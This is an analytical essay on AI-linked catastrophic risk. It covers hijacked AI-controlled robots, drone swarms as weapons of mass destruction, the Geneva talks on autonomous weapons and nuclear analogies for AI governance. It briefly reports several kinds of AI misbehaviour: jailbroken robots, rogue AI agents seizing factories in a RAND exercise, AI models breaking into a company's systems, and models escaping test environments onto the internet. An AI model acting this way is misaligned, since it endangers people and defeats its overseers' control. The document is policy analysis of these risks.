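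The language model can also be a weakness. "Jailbreaking" means wording a request so that an AI model ignores its safety rules. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, cite experiments in which researchers jailbroke AI-controlled robots, and warn that the same method could make commercial robots hurt people. This is a real problem, but jailbreaking one robot does not give the attacker control of the others, and the RAND scenario would require a way to reach a whole fleet at once.

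Surve and colleagues had found no major public cyberattack on humanoid robots by August 2025. They matched 39 known kinds of attack against 35 defences and scored how well three robots were protected, with results from 39.9% to 79.5%. The scores measure each robot's defences, not the chance that somebody will break in. But the wide gap between them suggests that a method that works on one model may fail on another, which would make taking over every robot much harder than taking over one company's robots.

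An attacker who controls the manufacturer doesn't need a flaw, because a malicious update would look like a normal one. This is why the RAND team worries about American dependence on Chinese suppliers. That is a reasonable worry about the future, but the industry alliance quoted by ChinaTechNews suggests that almost all humanoid shipments are now in China. If so, a mass hijacking of humanoids today would mostly hurt people there.

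### Could an AI direct them, and could anyone stop it?

An AI would need to break into the robots and then control their bodies. There is now good evidence that it could do some of the breaking in, since OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, though no robots were involved. The evidence that it could control the robots is much weaker. Perlo and colleagues describe a persistent "reality gap", in which models trained in simulations fail to behave as intended in the physical world. If engineers with full access to a robot can't get it to unload a lorry reliably, an attacker will probably struggle to control it too.

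An attacker can tolerate more mistakes than an employer. A robot that drops one box in ten is useless in a warehouse, but an attack can still do harm if one vehicle in ten misses its target. If the robots carry computers large enough to run the AI that controls them, they can keep acting after they lose their connection. Otherwise the AI has to send commands over a network, which defenders can cut.

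*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a tabletop exercise that RAND ran four times from the spring of 2025 to explore how defenders might respond. About 50 people, a third of them current or former US officials, played the president's senior national security advisers. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, nearly twice the toll of the Tokyo sarin attack. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents acting on their own were responsible and had begun to take over factories.

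The players thought the government would be poor at shutting down such systems. They didn't know which ones to unplug first, and they expected to need help from manufacturers, some of them abroad. Some wanted physical shutdown switches built into the machines, because a software switch might fail once an attacker controls the software. The players also disagreed about how to respond, which depended on who was to blame. If China was behind the attack, the government would need to prepare militarily against it, but if a rogue AI was responsible, the government would need China's help.

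The exercise is good evidence that officials lack a plan. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would lose, because the designers had already decided that the attack would succeed and the AI would spread around the world. A two-hour discussion also can't show how quickly engineers would find and fix the flaw.

The four premises are not independent, so multiplying four separate guesses would probably underestimate the scenario's probability. An AI good enough to control unfamiliar robots would probably also be good at finding flaws in them and at outpacing defenders, and better AI would give companies a reason to buy more robots. The scenario could therefore go from far-fetched to plausible fairly quickly. But defenders would have the same AI and could use it to find flaws first.

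### What safeguards would cost

The RAND team arranges its safeguards as a pyramid. The bottom layer is safe design, such as having a robot move somewhere harmless and wait if it malfunctions. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer consists of laws, including liability for manufacturers, compulsory standards and bans on the most dangerous combinations of abilities. The team suggests, for example, that civilian robots should not carry weapons, and that a robot should have only the strength, sensors and computing power its job requires.

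Some of these safeguards work against each other. Vermeer and his co-authors suggest that robots should accept software updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station. This would make a sudden mass hijacking harder, but it would also delay urgent repairs, because every robot would first have to return to a station. They also propose an encrypted wireless link through which authorised people could take control in an emergency. An attacker who gained control of that link would have the access needed for a mass hijacking.

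They find few restrictions, if any, that would reduce the danger without an economic cost. The abilities that make a robot useful to its owner, such as a humanoid's ability to do many different tasks, also make it useful to a hijacker. Bans would also be hard to enforce with so many machines to inspect. They therefore prefer restrictions that depend on the setting, so that a robot vacuum cleaner would be allowed in most offices but banned from a military command centre. They think acting now would be cheaper than acting later, because manufacturers haven't yet settled on their designs.

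According to Perlo and colleagues, existing American, European and British rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars don't suit machines that act with a lot of independence and keep learning after testing. They recommend compulsory testing and certification, and clearer rules about who is liable for harm. They also cite reports of more injuries in workplaces that introduced AI-controlled robots. These injuries are a more ordinary problem than an insurgency, but they are easier to measure because they are already happening.

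### How the harm differs from that of CBRN weapons

Delivery robots have a civilian use, whereas nuclear warheads and nerve agent shells are made only as weapons, so a government can ban people from owning these weapons without much loss to anyone. The contrast is weaker for other CBRN weapons. The caesium in the Goiânia accident came from a machine for treating cancer, and much of the equipment for making a biological weapon is ordinary laboratory equipment. Things built for peaceful purposes can also do great damage, as when hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people with four airliners on 11 September 2001.

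The harm that robots do depends on how many of them there are. If an attacker controls a share *c* of *N* robots, and each kills an average of *h* people before somebody stops it,

deaths = *N* × *c* × *h*.

Counterpoint expects makers to ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker took over 43% of them, which is Agibot's recent market share, and that one in ten of the hijacked robots killed one person. The attack would kill 2,150 people, about a fortieth of the lowest estimate for Hiroshima. With 1.2 million robots and the same assumptions, about 52,000 people would die. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and it is probably much too high for the clumsy humanoids of 2026.

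A contagious disease works differently, because a single infected person can start an epidemic. Malicious software can also spread from robot to robot, but the number of robots limits its spread, whereas a pathogen has eight billion people to infect. Robots that could build more robots would remove this limit, though nothing on the market comes close to doing so without people. A more immediate weakness of the formula is that *h* varies enormously. One vehicle that reaches a fuel depot can do more damage than hundreds in empty streets, and the loss of a port or a water supply can hurt people who never come near a robot.

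People can also patch robots or switch them off, while nobody can recall a virus or a cloud of sarin. This is the biggest and most reassuring difference, provided the defenders still control the updates and the switches. If they don't, somebody has to disable the machines by hand, one at a time, or wait for the batteries to run down. Switching robots off also becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on them. A city would struggle without the machines that deliver its food and medicine, particularly if the people who used to do those jobs had found other work.

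## Drone swarms and the definition of a weapon of mass destruction

Armed drones are a harder case for the CBRN category than AI in general because they are plainly weapons, bought by armies to kill people, while a chatbot is not. The 1948 UN definition of a weapon of mass destruction (WMD) includes future weapons of comparable destructive effect. One drone with a small explosive charge does nothing comparable to an atomic bomb, but some researchers and campaigners argue that a large enough group of drones, choosing their own targets, would be a WMD.

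### Piloted drones, autonomous weapons and swarms

The argument for classing drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction is about drones that choose whom to attack and coordinate with one another. In most large drone attacks the drones do neither, though news reports often call any large attack a swarm.

| Kind | Who chooses the target | Who steers at the end | Drones per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
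| Remotely piloted drone | The operator | The operator | Usually one |
| Drone with automated final guidance | The operator | Software | Usually one at a time |
| Autonomous weapon | Software | Software | Potentially many |
| True swarm | The operator or software, depending on the design | Usually software, with the drones sharing information | Many |

Automated final guidance is useful because jamming can cut the radio link between pilot and drone just before it hits. The software steers the drone to a target that a person has already chosen. A swarm can also be an autonomous weapon, but not if its operator approves every strike. Some autonomous weapons are single drones that search for targets on their own, so they are not swarms.

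The UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) provisionally describes such a system, in its *Rolling text* (2025), as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Weapons with some of these abilities have existed for decades. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, note that navies had torpedoes that homed in on sound in the Second World War, and that dozens of countries have ships with guns that shoot down missiles automatically. They cite a 2017 survey that found 49 deployed systems able to engage targets without an operator. The United States has tested a swarm of 103 small drones, launched from aircraft, that adjusted their formation together.

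### What armies had used by late 2026

Drones now cause most of the military casualties in the Russia-Ukraine war. Ukraine counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026 and attributed 32,739 of these casualties, about 70%, to drones, according to The Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). In May, Oleksiy Melnyk, a former Ukrainian defence official, had put the share at 70% to 80%, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says* (2026).

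These figures come only from Ukraine, and Russia publishes no comprehensive figures to compare them with. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says it has every hit on video, but units earn points towards new equipment for verified hits, which gives them a reason to claim as many as they can.

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) records at least 372 civilians killed and 1,981 injured in October 2026. Short-range drones caused 19% of these casualties, while long-range missiles and drones together caused more than half, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026). Because the mission counts long-range drones together with missiles, the share for all drones could be anywhere from about a fifth to about three-quarters.

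President Volodymyr Zelensky said in October 2024 that Ukraine could make four million drones a year. The country's procurement agency contracted for four times as many drones in 2026 as in 2025, according to Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026).

As far as outsiders can tell, a person flew or at least aimed nearly all of these drones. There is much less evidence of drones selecting targets on their own. In 2021 a UN report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya without human control. Maas and colleagues also describe Israel's use of drone swarms to find and strike targets in Gaza in May 2021. Drones capable of full autonomy reportedly flew in Ukraine in 2022, but Maas and colleagues could not establish whether anyone had switched that mode on, a general problem with evidence of this kind.

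Little had changed by November 2026. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) said that armies in some conflicts had used drones that strike on their own, though not widely. Ukrainian operators increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of piloting each one, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, but manufacturers expect that a person will still decide whether to strike. No army is publicly known to have killed large numbers of people with an autonomous swarm.

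### The argument for calling swarms weapons of mass destruction

Zachary Kallenborn, who researches both drones and WMD, has argued that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms count as WMD because they could do enormous harm and cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, emphasises that one person can launch thousands of weapons if they need no human supervision. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about dangerous technologies, dramatised this idea in its "Slaughterbots" films, in which tiny drones carrying explosives kill people one by one.

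Kallenborn writes that drone swarms "could cause the same level of destruction, death, and injury" as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though he does not think a swarm would match a hydrogen bomb. Even if he is right, a swarm wouldn't necessarily meet the 1948 definition, because a high death toll was never enough. In March 1945 nearly 300 American bombers burned down much of Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people, which is within the range of estimates for Hiroshima, but three years later the UN commission left incendiary bombs off its list. Ukraine says its drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers in the first ten months of 2026, and hardly anyone calls those drones weapons of mass destruction.

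The commission seems to have been thinking about what a single weapon can do, so whether a swarm is a weapon of mass destruction depends largely on whether it counts as one weapon or many. Each drone in a swarm of 200,000 kills about as many people as a rifle bullet, but the swarm as a whole may be comparable to the Hiroshima bomb.

Russell's point about the single operator is the best reason for counting a swarm as one weapon, though it doesn't concern destructive effect. The Tokyo raid needed thousands of airmen to carry out their orders, and 100,000 piloted drones attacking at once would need roughly 100,000 pilots. With an autonomous swarm, one person's decision could be enough to start the attack. But other people would still have to build, arm, charge and transport the drones, and any of them might refuse or reveal the plan.

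The claim about civilians is probably true of many autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users will probably not know who or what a weapon will strike, or when and where. That is a serious problem under the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters. But landmines can't make that distinction either, and they are conventional weapons. A nuclear warhead that sank a warship in mid-ocean might kill only sailors, and it would still be a weapon of mass destruction. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the films, where the drones are frightening because they are so good at picking out particular people.

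The case for calling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction depends mainly on how many people a swarm could kill and on treating the swarm as a single weapon. A critic can accept everything Kallenborn and Russell say about what swarms could do and still reject the label because each drone is a separate weapon.

### How the death toll grows

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has estimated the cost of an attack on this scale. He assumed that a drone could cost $100, that half of the drones would succeed, and that the means of delivering them would double the total cost. On those assumptions, an attack causing 100,000 casualties would require 200,000 drones and cost $40 million.

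The estimate depends heavily on how many drones the defenders stop. If an attacker launches *N* drones, defenders stop a share *s* of them, and each drone that gets through has a chance *p* of killing one person,

deaths = *N* × (1 − *s*) × *p*.

The table uses Aguirre's 50% for *p* and his doubling for delivery, and it counts his casualties as deaths. It also includes a price of $1,000 per drone, because $100 would be very cheap for an armed drone that can find people by itself.

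| Share of drones stopped | Deaths from 200,000 drones | Drones needed for 100,000 deaths | Cost at $100 each | Cost at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 200,000 | $40 million | $400 million |
| 50% | 50,000 | 400,000 | $80 million | $800 million |
| 90% | 10,000 | 2 million | $400 million | $4 billion |
| 99% | 1,000 | 20 million | $4 billion | $40 billion |

The bottom right-hand figure is a thousand times Aguirre's estimate, yet none of the table's assumptions is absurd. Nobody has good data for choosing between the rows, since no city has faced such an attack. The Ukrainian figures don't help much because they include the people hit but not the number of drones used. Aguirre's 50% may already allow for some defences, in which case the upper rows understate the attacker's chances.

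The formula's least realistic assumption is that the share *s* is fixed. Defenders have a limited number of interceptors, so a very large attack might overwhelm the defences and let a much bigger share of the later drones through. But people would go indoors once they realised what was happening, so the last 10,000 drones would have more trouble finding victims than the first 10,000.

Still, as with hijacked robots, the death toll from a drone swarm is roughly proportional to the number of machines, whereas a contagious pathogen spreads by itself. Suppose an attacker infects 10 people and each infected person infects two others. The tenth round adds about 10,000 cases and the twentieth about 10 million. Starting with 20 people instead of 10 only puts the epidemic one round ahead.

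Defences against drones and disease also work differently. Stopping half of 200,000 drones saves half of the victims. Halving the spread of this imaginary disease, so that each patient infects one other person instead of two, stops the outbreak from growing, and any further reduction makes it shrink. Public health measures can therefore prevent a much larger share of infections than the share of transmission they block, but if each patient still infects more than one other person, the number of victims keeps rising until too few people are left to infect.

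A nuclear bomb doesn't multiply after its release, but a single device can be made far more destructive. Some Cold War thermonuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful than the bombs of 1945. Making a swarm a thousand times deadlier would require building vastly more drones or giving each one a much more powerful weapon.

### Why swarms may never be a global catastrophe

Maas and colleagues asked whether autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe, defined as at least a million deaths across several regions within minutes to several years. They concluded that swarms were unlikely to do so in the near future. Under Aguirre's assumptions, killing a million people would take two million drones if there were no defences. If defenders stopped 90% of the drones, it would take 20 million, whereas worldwide sales of consumer drones were about five million in 2020.

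Maas and colleagues also compared prices. American B61 nuclear bombs cost an estimated $4.9 million each, without the aircraft, and North Korean warheads between $18 million and $53 million. Aguirre's $40 million swarm is within the North Korean range, so they thought swarms somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, "although not dramatically so". But only a government that already has a nuclear programme can get warheads at these prices. Maas and colleagues acknowledge that swarms might attract governments or groups without enriched uranium or plutonium, because the parts for a swarm are easier to get.

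Maas and colleagues' argument about supply now looks weak. It drew on a 2019 forecast by Janes, a defence information company, that the world would buy 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. To reach the casualties that Ukraine claims for the first ten months of 2026, 2,000 drones would each have had to kill or wound about 150 Russian soldiers. Janes presumably had much larger aircraft in mind. Maas and colleagues did allow that a determined state could raise production quickly, and this has now happened. But Ukraine uses its drones as it gets them, and no one has shown that it is possible to store millions of them, keep them charged and launch them within a few hours.

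A drone small enough to slip through a window has little room for a battery, a processor and an explosive. A larger drone could carry a bomb that kills dozens, but the attacker would also have to obtain a bomb for each drone. Alexey Turchin, who has written about drone swarms as a global risk, thinks they could become catastrophic only under very specific conditions, including extremely low prices, defences that lag behind, and armies that plan to use swarms as strategic weapons.

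It is also hard to say who would want such a swarm. States with nuclear weapons can already destroy cities without one. Terrorists might want one, but would struggle to assemble hundreds of thousands of drones unnoticed. Most armies want drones for ordinary fighting, where they are extremely effective. In Ukraine, drones are a threat up to 20 kilometres from the front, and Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. Drones are therefore harder to give up than chemical and biological weapons, which most armies could do without and lose little.

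This reassuring case is weakest for a government that uses drones against its own people. The victims would have no air defences, the killing could continue for months, and the government would not need soldiers willing to shoot. Maas and colleagues list mass repression and genocide among the uses that researchers have hardly studied, along with swarms that deliver chemical or biological agents, though an attack with such agents would already count as using a weapon of mass destruction.

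Kallenborn and his critics disagree less than it seems. The Hiroshima bomb would not meet the million-death standard for a global catastrophe, so a drone swarm could fall far short of that standard and still be comparable to a weapon on the 1948 list.

### What the label would change

Classifying drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction would change little in law. The 1948 definition does not ban anything. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and a 1971 treaty forbids them on the seabed, but few people worry about swarms in either place. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep dangerous weapons from terrorists, names nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so relabelling swarms would not bring them under it. American criminal law already uses the term loosely. A jury convicted one of the Boston Marathon bombers,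 whose bombs were made from pressure cookers, of using a weapon of mass destruction.

The more plausible benefit of calling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction is stigma. Campaigners have increasingly used the label, presumably because governments find such weapons embarrassing to defend. But the label could also make smaller autonomous weapons look acceptable by comparison, and it carries less stigma if people apply it to things much less destructive than a nuclear bomb. A ban doesn't require the label either. States outlawed blinding laser weapons in 1995 because they found them cruel, without classifying them as weapons of mass destruction.

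### The talks in Geneva

The ban on blinding lasers is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the same convention for more than a decade. They have treated these weapons as conventional and argued mostly about human control and the laws of war, not about how many people a swarm could kill.

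The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. In 2021 its review conference, held every five years, ended without progress after Japan, the United States and others blocked moves towards binding rules, The Japan Times (2021) reported. The expert group then spent three years on possible elements of an agreement and adopted its report on 4 September 2026, without deciding whether the agreement should be binding, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). American and Russian delegates had removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike, RBC-Ukraine reported.

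A rule requiring human control could limit the size of a swarm attack even if it never mentioned swarms. If one person had to approve every target and took ten seconds over each, approving 100,000 targets would take more than 11 days without a break.

Campaigners wanted the next review conference, in November 2026, to open negotiations on a binding protocol and finish them within a year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). UN Secretary-General Guterres had wanted states to conclude a legally binding agreement by 2026. More than 100 states favoured new law, and Ukraine and China were among those that expressed support for a protocol or said they were ready to support one.

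Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates cut back the text during the last night. Around two in the morning on 21 November, they were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The states agreed to elaborate an instrument by consensus by 2028 but left its legal status undecided.

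Accounts differ on how far the United States was responsible for this. Løvold, who works for an advocacy group that supports a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of a Guardian report, diplomats said that Russia had deliberately dragged out the talks while the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept. But the United States did not want a binding treaty either, and by the same account neither did Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea or Turkey.

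Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might also be seen as falling short, the Los Angeles Times reported. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the convention. A group of governments frustrated with the same consensus rule did this in 1997, when they concluded a separate treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

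## Nuclear control and deterrence as models for governing AI

The Geneva talks concern weapons that use AI. People who want to govern advanced AI itself usually look to nuclear history, which offers them an inspectorate, several treaties and a theory of deterrence to copy. Most of their proposals rely on an argument with four premises:

1. AI could do harm on the scale of nuclear weapons.
2. Nuclear control has worked.
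3. It worked because of certain conditions, such as materials that inspectors can count and rivals who each had a lot to lose.
4. AI meets those conditions, or has substitutes for them.

If all four are true, a similar system should work for AI. The first premise only explains why anyone would want such a system.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Some study the 1940s, when governments were first deciding how to handle the bomb. Others borrow strategic ideas such as deterrence, or look at treaties and international bodies. The newest group studies the domestic rules for nuclear power stations and is fairly optimistic, because those rules already exist and one country can adapt them alone. Hatz excluded articles that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth.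 That probably removed some critics, so the review is not a representative survey of researchers' opinions. The scholars in her sample tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology.

### Has nuclear control worked?

The heads of AI companies favour the first premise. Amodei has described the most powerful models as nuclear material that someone could turn into weapons, according to a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval published in Russian translation. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, objects to equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, warning that this could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

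In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn also argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and that even one old, crude bomb transforms its position in the world. The value of AI instead rises gradually with its quality, as it does for engines or machine guns. A nuclear treaty can therefore draw its line at possession, but an AI treaty would have to choose a level of capability and defend that choice every time the technology improved. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might be an exception because it could give its first owner a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

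The second premise has distinguished supporters. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, calls for the kind of strategic doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War. On the face of it the record is impressive. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states might become nuclear powers within a decade, and there are only nine today. But the *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that international institutions deserve less of the credit than they usually get. These are its explanations for why various countries gave up their programmes:

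| Country | What ended the programme |
|---|---|
| South Korea, Taiwan | American pressure, combined with security guarantees and access to markets |
| Iraq, Syria | Israeli air strikes |
| Libya | Long pressure from the United States and Britain |
| Sweden, Switzerland | Cost |
| Argentina, Brazil | New democratic governments that preferred regional cooperation |
| South Africa | The end of apartheid, after the country had built six warheads |

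The essay does not credit inspectors with ending any of these programmes. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan wanted nuclear weapons badly enough to resist outside pressure, and all four acquired them. If the essay is right, an AI agency with inspectors but no superpower backing would copy the less effective part of the nuclear system.

The essay slightly overrates air strikes, though. Iraq continued its nuclear programme in secret after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, and the programme's scale became clear only when inspectors went in after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspections probably also made some of the other bargains easier to keep. A government that gives up the bomb wants to know that its neighbours have done the same, and it can't learn that from a promise of American protection.

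Nuclear weapons have also gone unused in war since 1945, which the essay attributes in large part to luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were there. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) treats failures inside the two countries' military organisations as a possible cause of a war that neither leader intended.

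*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) gives the more familiar explanation, that the superpowers avoided total war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. Deterrence and luck may both have played a part. Deterrence can stop a leader from choosing war, but it does much less to stop a frightened submarine crew from firing a nuclear weapon. To the extent that luck prevented war, a government that copied nuclear institutions for AI would also copy their unknown chance of failure.

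The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led the two superpowers to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow the following year and to begin agreeing limits on nuclear tests. The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that recent AI incidents probably won't have the same effect. Models have broken out of test environments and reached the internet without permission, but they have not yet caused large-scale damage, and most people have never encountered such an incident. It also argues that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action, and that waiting for one would be too dangerous.

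The nuclear record is also unfinished. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and China are all trying to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more long-range weapons. The second premise is true if "worked" means that things have gone better than most experts expected, but much more doubtful if it means that anyone has found a reliable method.

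### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee working for the US State Department published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an early and ambitious plan for nuclear control. It proposed that an international authority should control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. Because no state would be allowed to do such work, any state caught doing it would obviously be cheating, and states would no longer need to trust one another's declarations.

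Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to lead the negotiations, presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. It would have barred members of the Security Council from vetoing punishment for violations. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system of control was in place. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban the bomb and destroy existing ones first, then work out the controls. At the end of the year the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

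The order mattered so much because each side would have had to take its risk first under the other's plan. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspection and stopped its research while the United States still had its bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to make more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed without being able to check whether anyone was building bombs in secret.

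Hatz reports several explanations for the failure, including Cold War hostility, concern for sovereignty, too much secrecy and political manoeuvring within the United States. In a 2025 study that she reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They conclude that a rival will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. A rule against training models more powerful than today's best would have this defect, because the country that already has the best model could keep it.

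Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divided the world just as unequally but has lasted. By the time of the treaty, both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons, and both gained if nobody else had any. On this reading, roughly equal danger for the two leading powers made control possible. The United States and China have reached no such shared understanding about AI. Each would first have to decide that winning the race was impossible or not worth the risk, but in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth quotes President Trump's view in September 2026 that "Whoever wins AI wins."

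Some researchers still draw encouragement from 1946. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed ideas that would normally have sounded naive, because the bomb had shocked them. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose history of the period is in Hatz's review, think another technological shock could make governments similarly receptive. That seems plausible, but the earlier period was short and ended with two nuclear powers and no international authority.

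### An atomic agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a more modest job than Baruch's authority would have had. It helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they are not diverting material to weapons, but it doesn't own reactors or uranium mines. A government declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then visit, weigh and sample the material, check the accounts, and leave seals and cameras behind. They aim to notice the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb (8 kg for plutonium), in time for other countries to react.

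If the figures don't add up, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council, but the agency can't force the country to comply. North Korea is the standard example. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their measurements, and in 1993 the board referred the case to the Security Council. The crisis that followed led to a deal with the United States in October 1994, under which North Korea shut down its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon while the agency monitored them. The deal broke down in late 2002, and the agency could not keep the facilities shut without it. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

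An AI agency could do several different things, and its supporters don't always say which they want. It could set safety standards, do research, share the benefits of AI or inspect data centres. Inspection is the hardest. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes how it might work for an agreement between the United States and China on large training runs, the computing jobs that produce new models:

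1. Both countries pass laws that oblige AI companies, cloud providers and owners of large computing clusters to keep records that would show signs of tampering.
2. A company declares any training run above an agreed amount of computing before it starts.
3. A jointly run secretariat receives limited reports on how the chips are being used and compares them with inventories of chips and other monitoring.
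4. If something looks wrong, the secretariat asks for "managed access", a visit under restrictions that protect unrelated secrets.
5. The two governments apply consequences that they agreed in advance for a serious breach.

This arrangement would give each country warning of what the other was doing, but it would not stop either from building anything. Daley thinks such an agreement is weaker than a limit on capability but still useful, because it makes surprises less likely. He admits that it depends on both countries wanting it. If a large lead in AI might bring permanent dominance, the country in front has little reason to tell the other its plans.

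Daley's other worry comes from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union nearly agreed to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so checking compliance would require on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt and how many foreign inspectors it would accept, not on a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year avoided the problem by still allowing underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

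Inspectors who learn enough to be sure that a country is complying also learn things its military would rather hide. Daley thinks AI makes this trade-off harder. Better software for analysing chip records would catch more cheating but would also let inspectors work out more about a company's methods. If the two governments restrict the records to prevent this, compliance becomes less certain, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections. Some chips may eventually be able to prove how they were used without revealing the details. That would ease the trade-off, though somebody would still have to find undeclared chips.

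Baker, whose 2023 study of nuclear verification is in Hatz's review, is more hopeful. He argues that the problems of verification could become about as manageable as those nuclear inspectors have handled, if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods early enough. Developing them in time would be hard, and several other studies in the review doubt that an international body could keep pace with AI at all.

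The IAEA carries out most of its inspections in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites they volunteer, and the United States and Russia checked each other's arsenals through separate treaties. In AI, the leading countries are the ones that most need checking. An agency closely modelled on the IAEA would mostly inspect countries without advanced models, so American–Soviet arms control is probably a better precedent for an agreement between the United States and China.

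Horowitz and Kahn would rather drop the nuclear model entirely. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, in which a few countries control something that others can't get without them, and they don't think chips are scarce enough to be controlled as uranium is. They recommend bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. This is good advice for most uses of AI, since a bank and its customers both benefit from a reliable test of lending software. It is less helpful for a secret race between governments. Airlines and their regulators mostly both want planes to land safely, and aviation standards aren't designed to expose a state that is trying to deceive others.

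LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. Nuclear power regulation offers some usable ideas. Under "affirmative safety", a developer has to show that the risk is below an agreed level, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that the product is dangerous. Special laws also make nuclear plant operators liable for accidents, usually with a cap on the amount and compulsory insurance. The United States had taken only a small step in this direction by June 2026, when President Trump signed an order asking some companies to let the government review powerful models 30 days before release, as the editors of Ferguson's article noted.

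### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, proposed a way to restrain the race that doesn't need an agency. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. They call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It works roughly like this:

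1. A state starts an all-out project to build superintelligence before anyone else.
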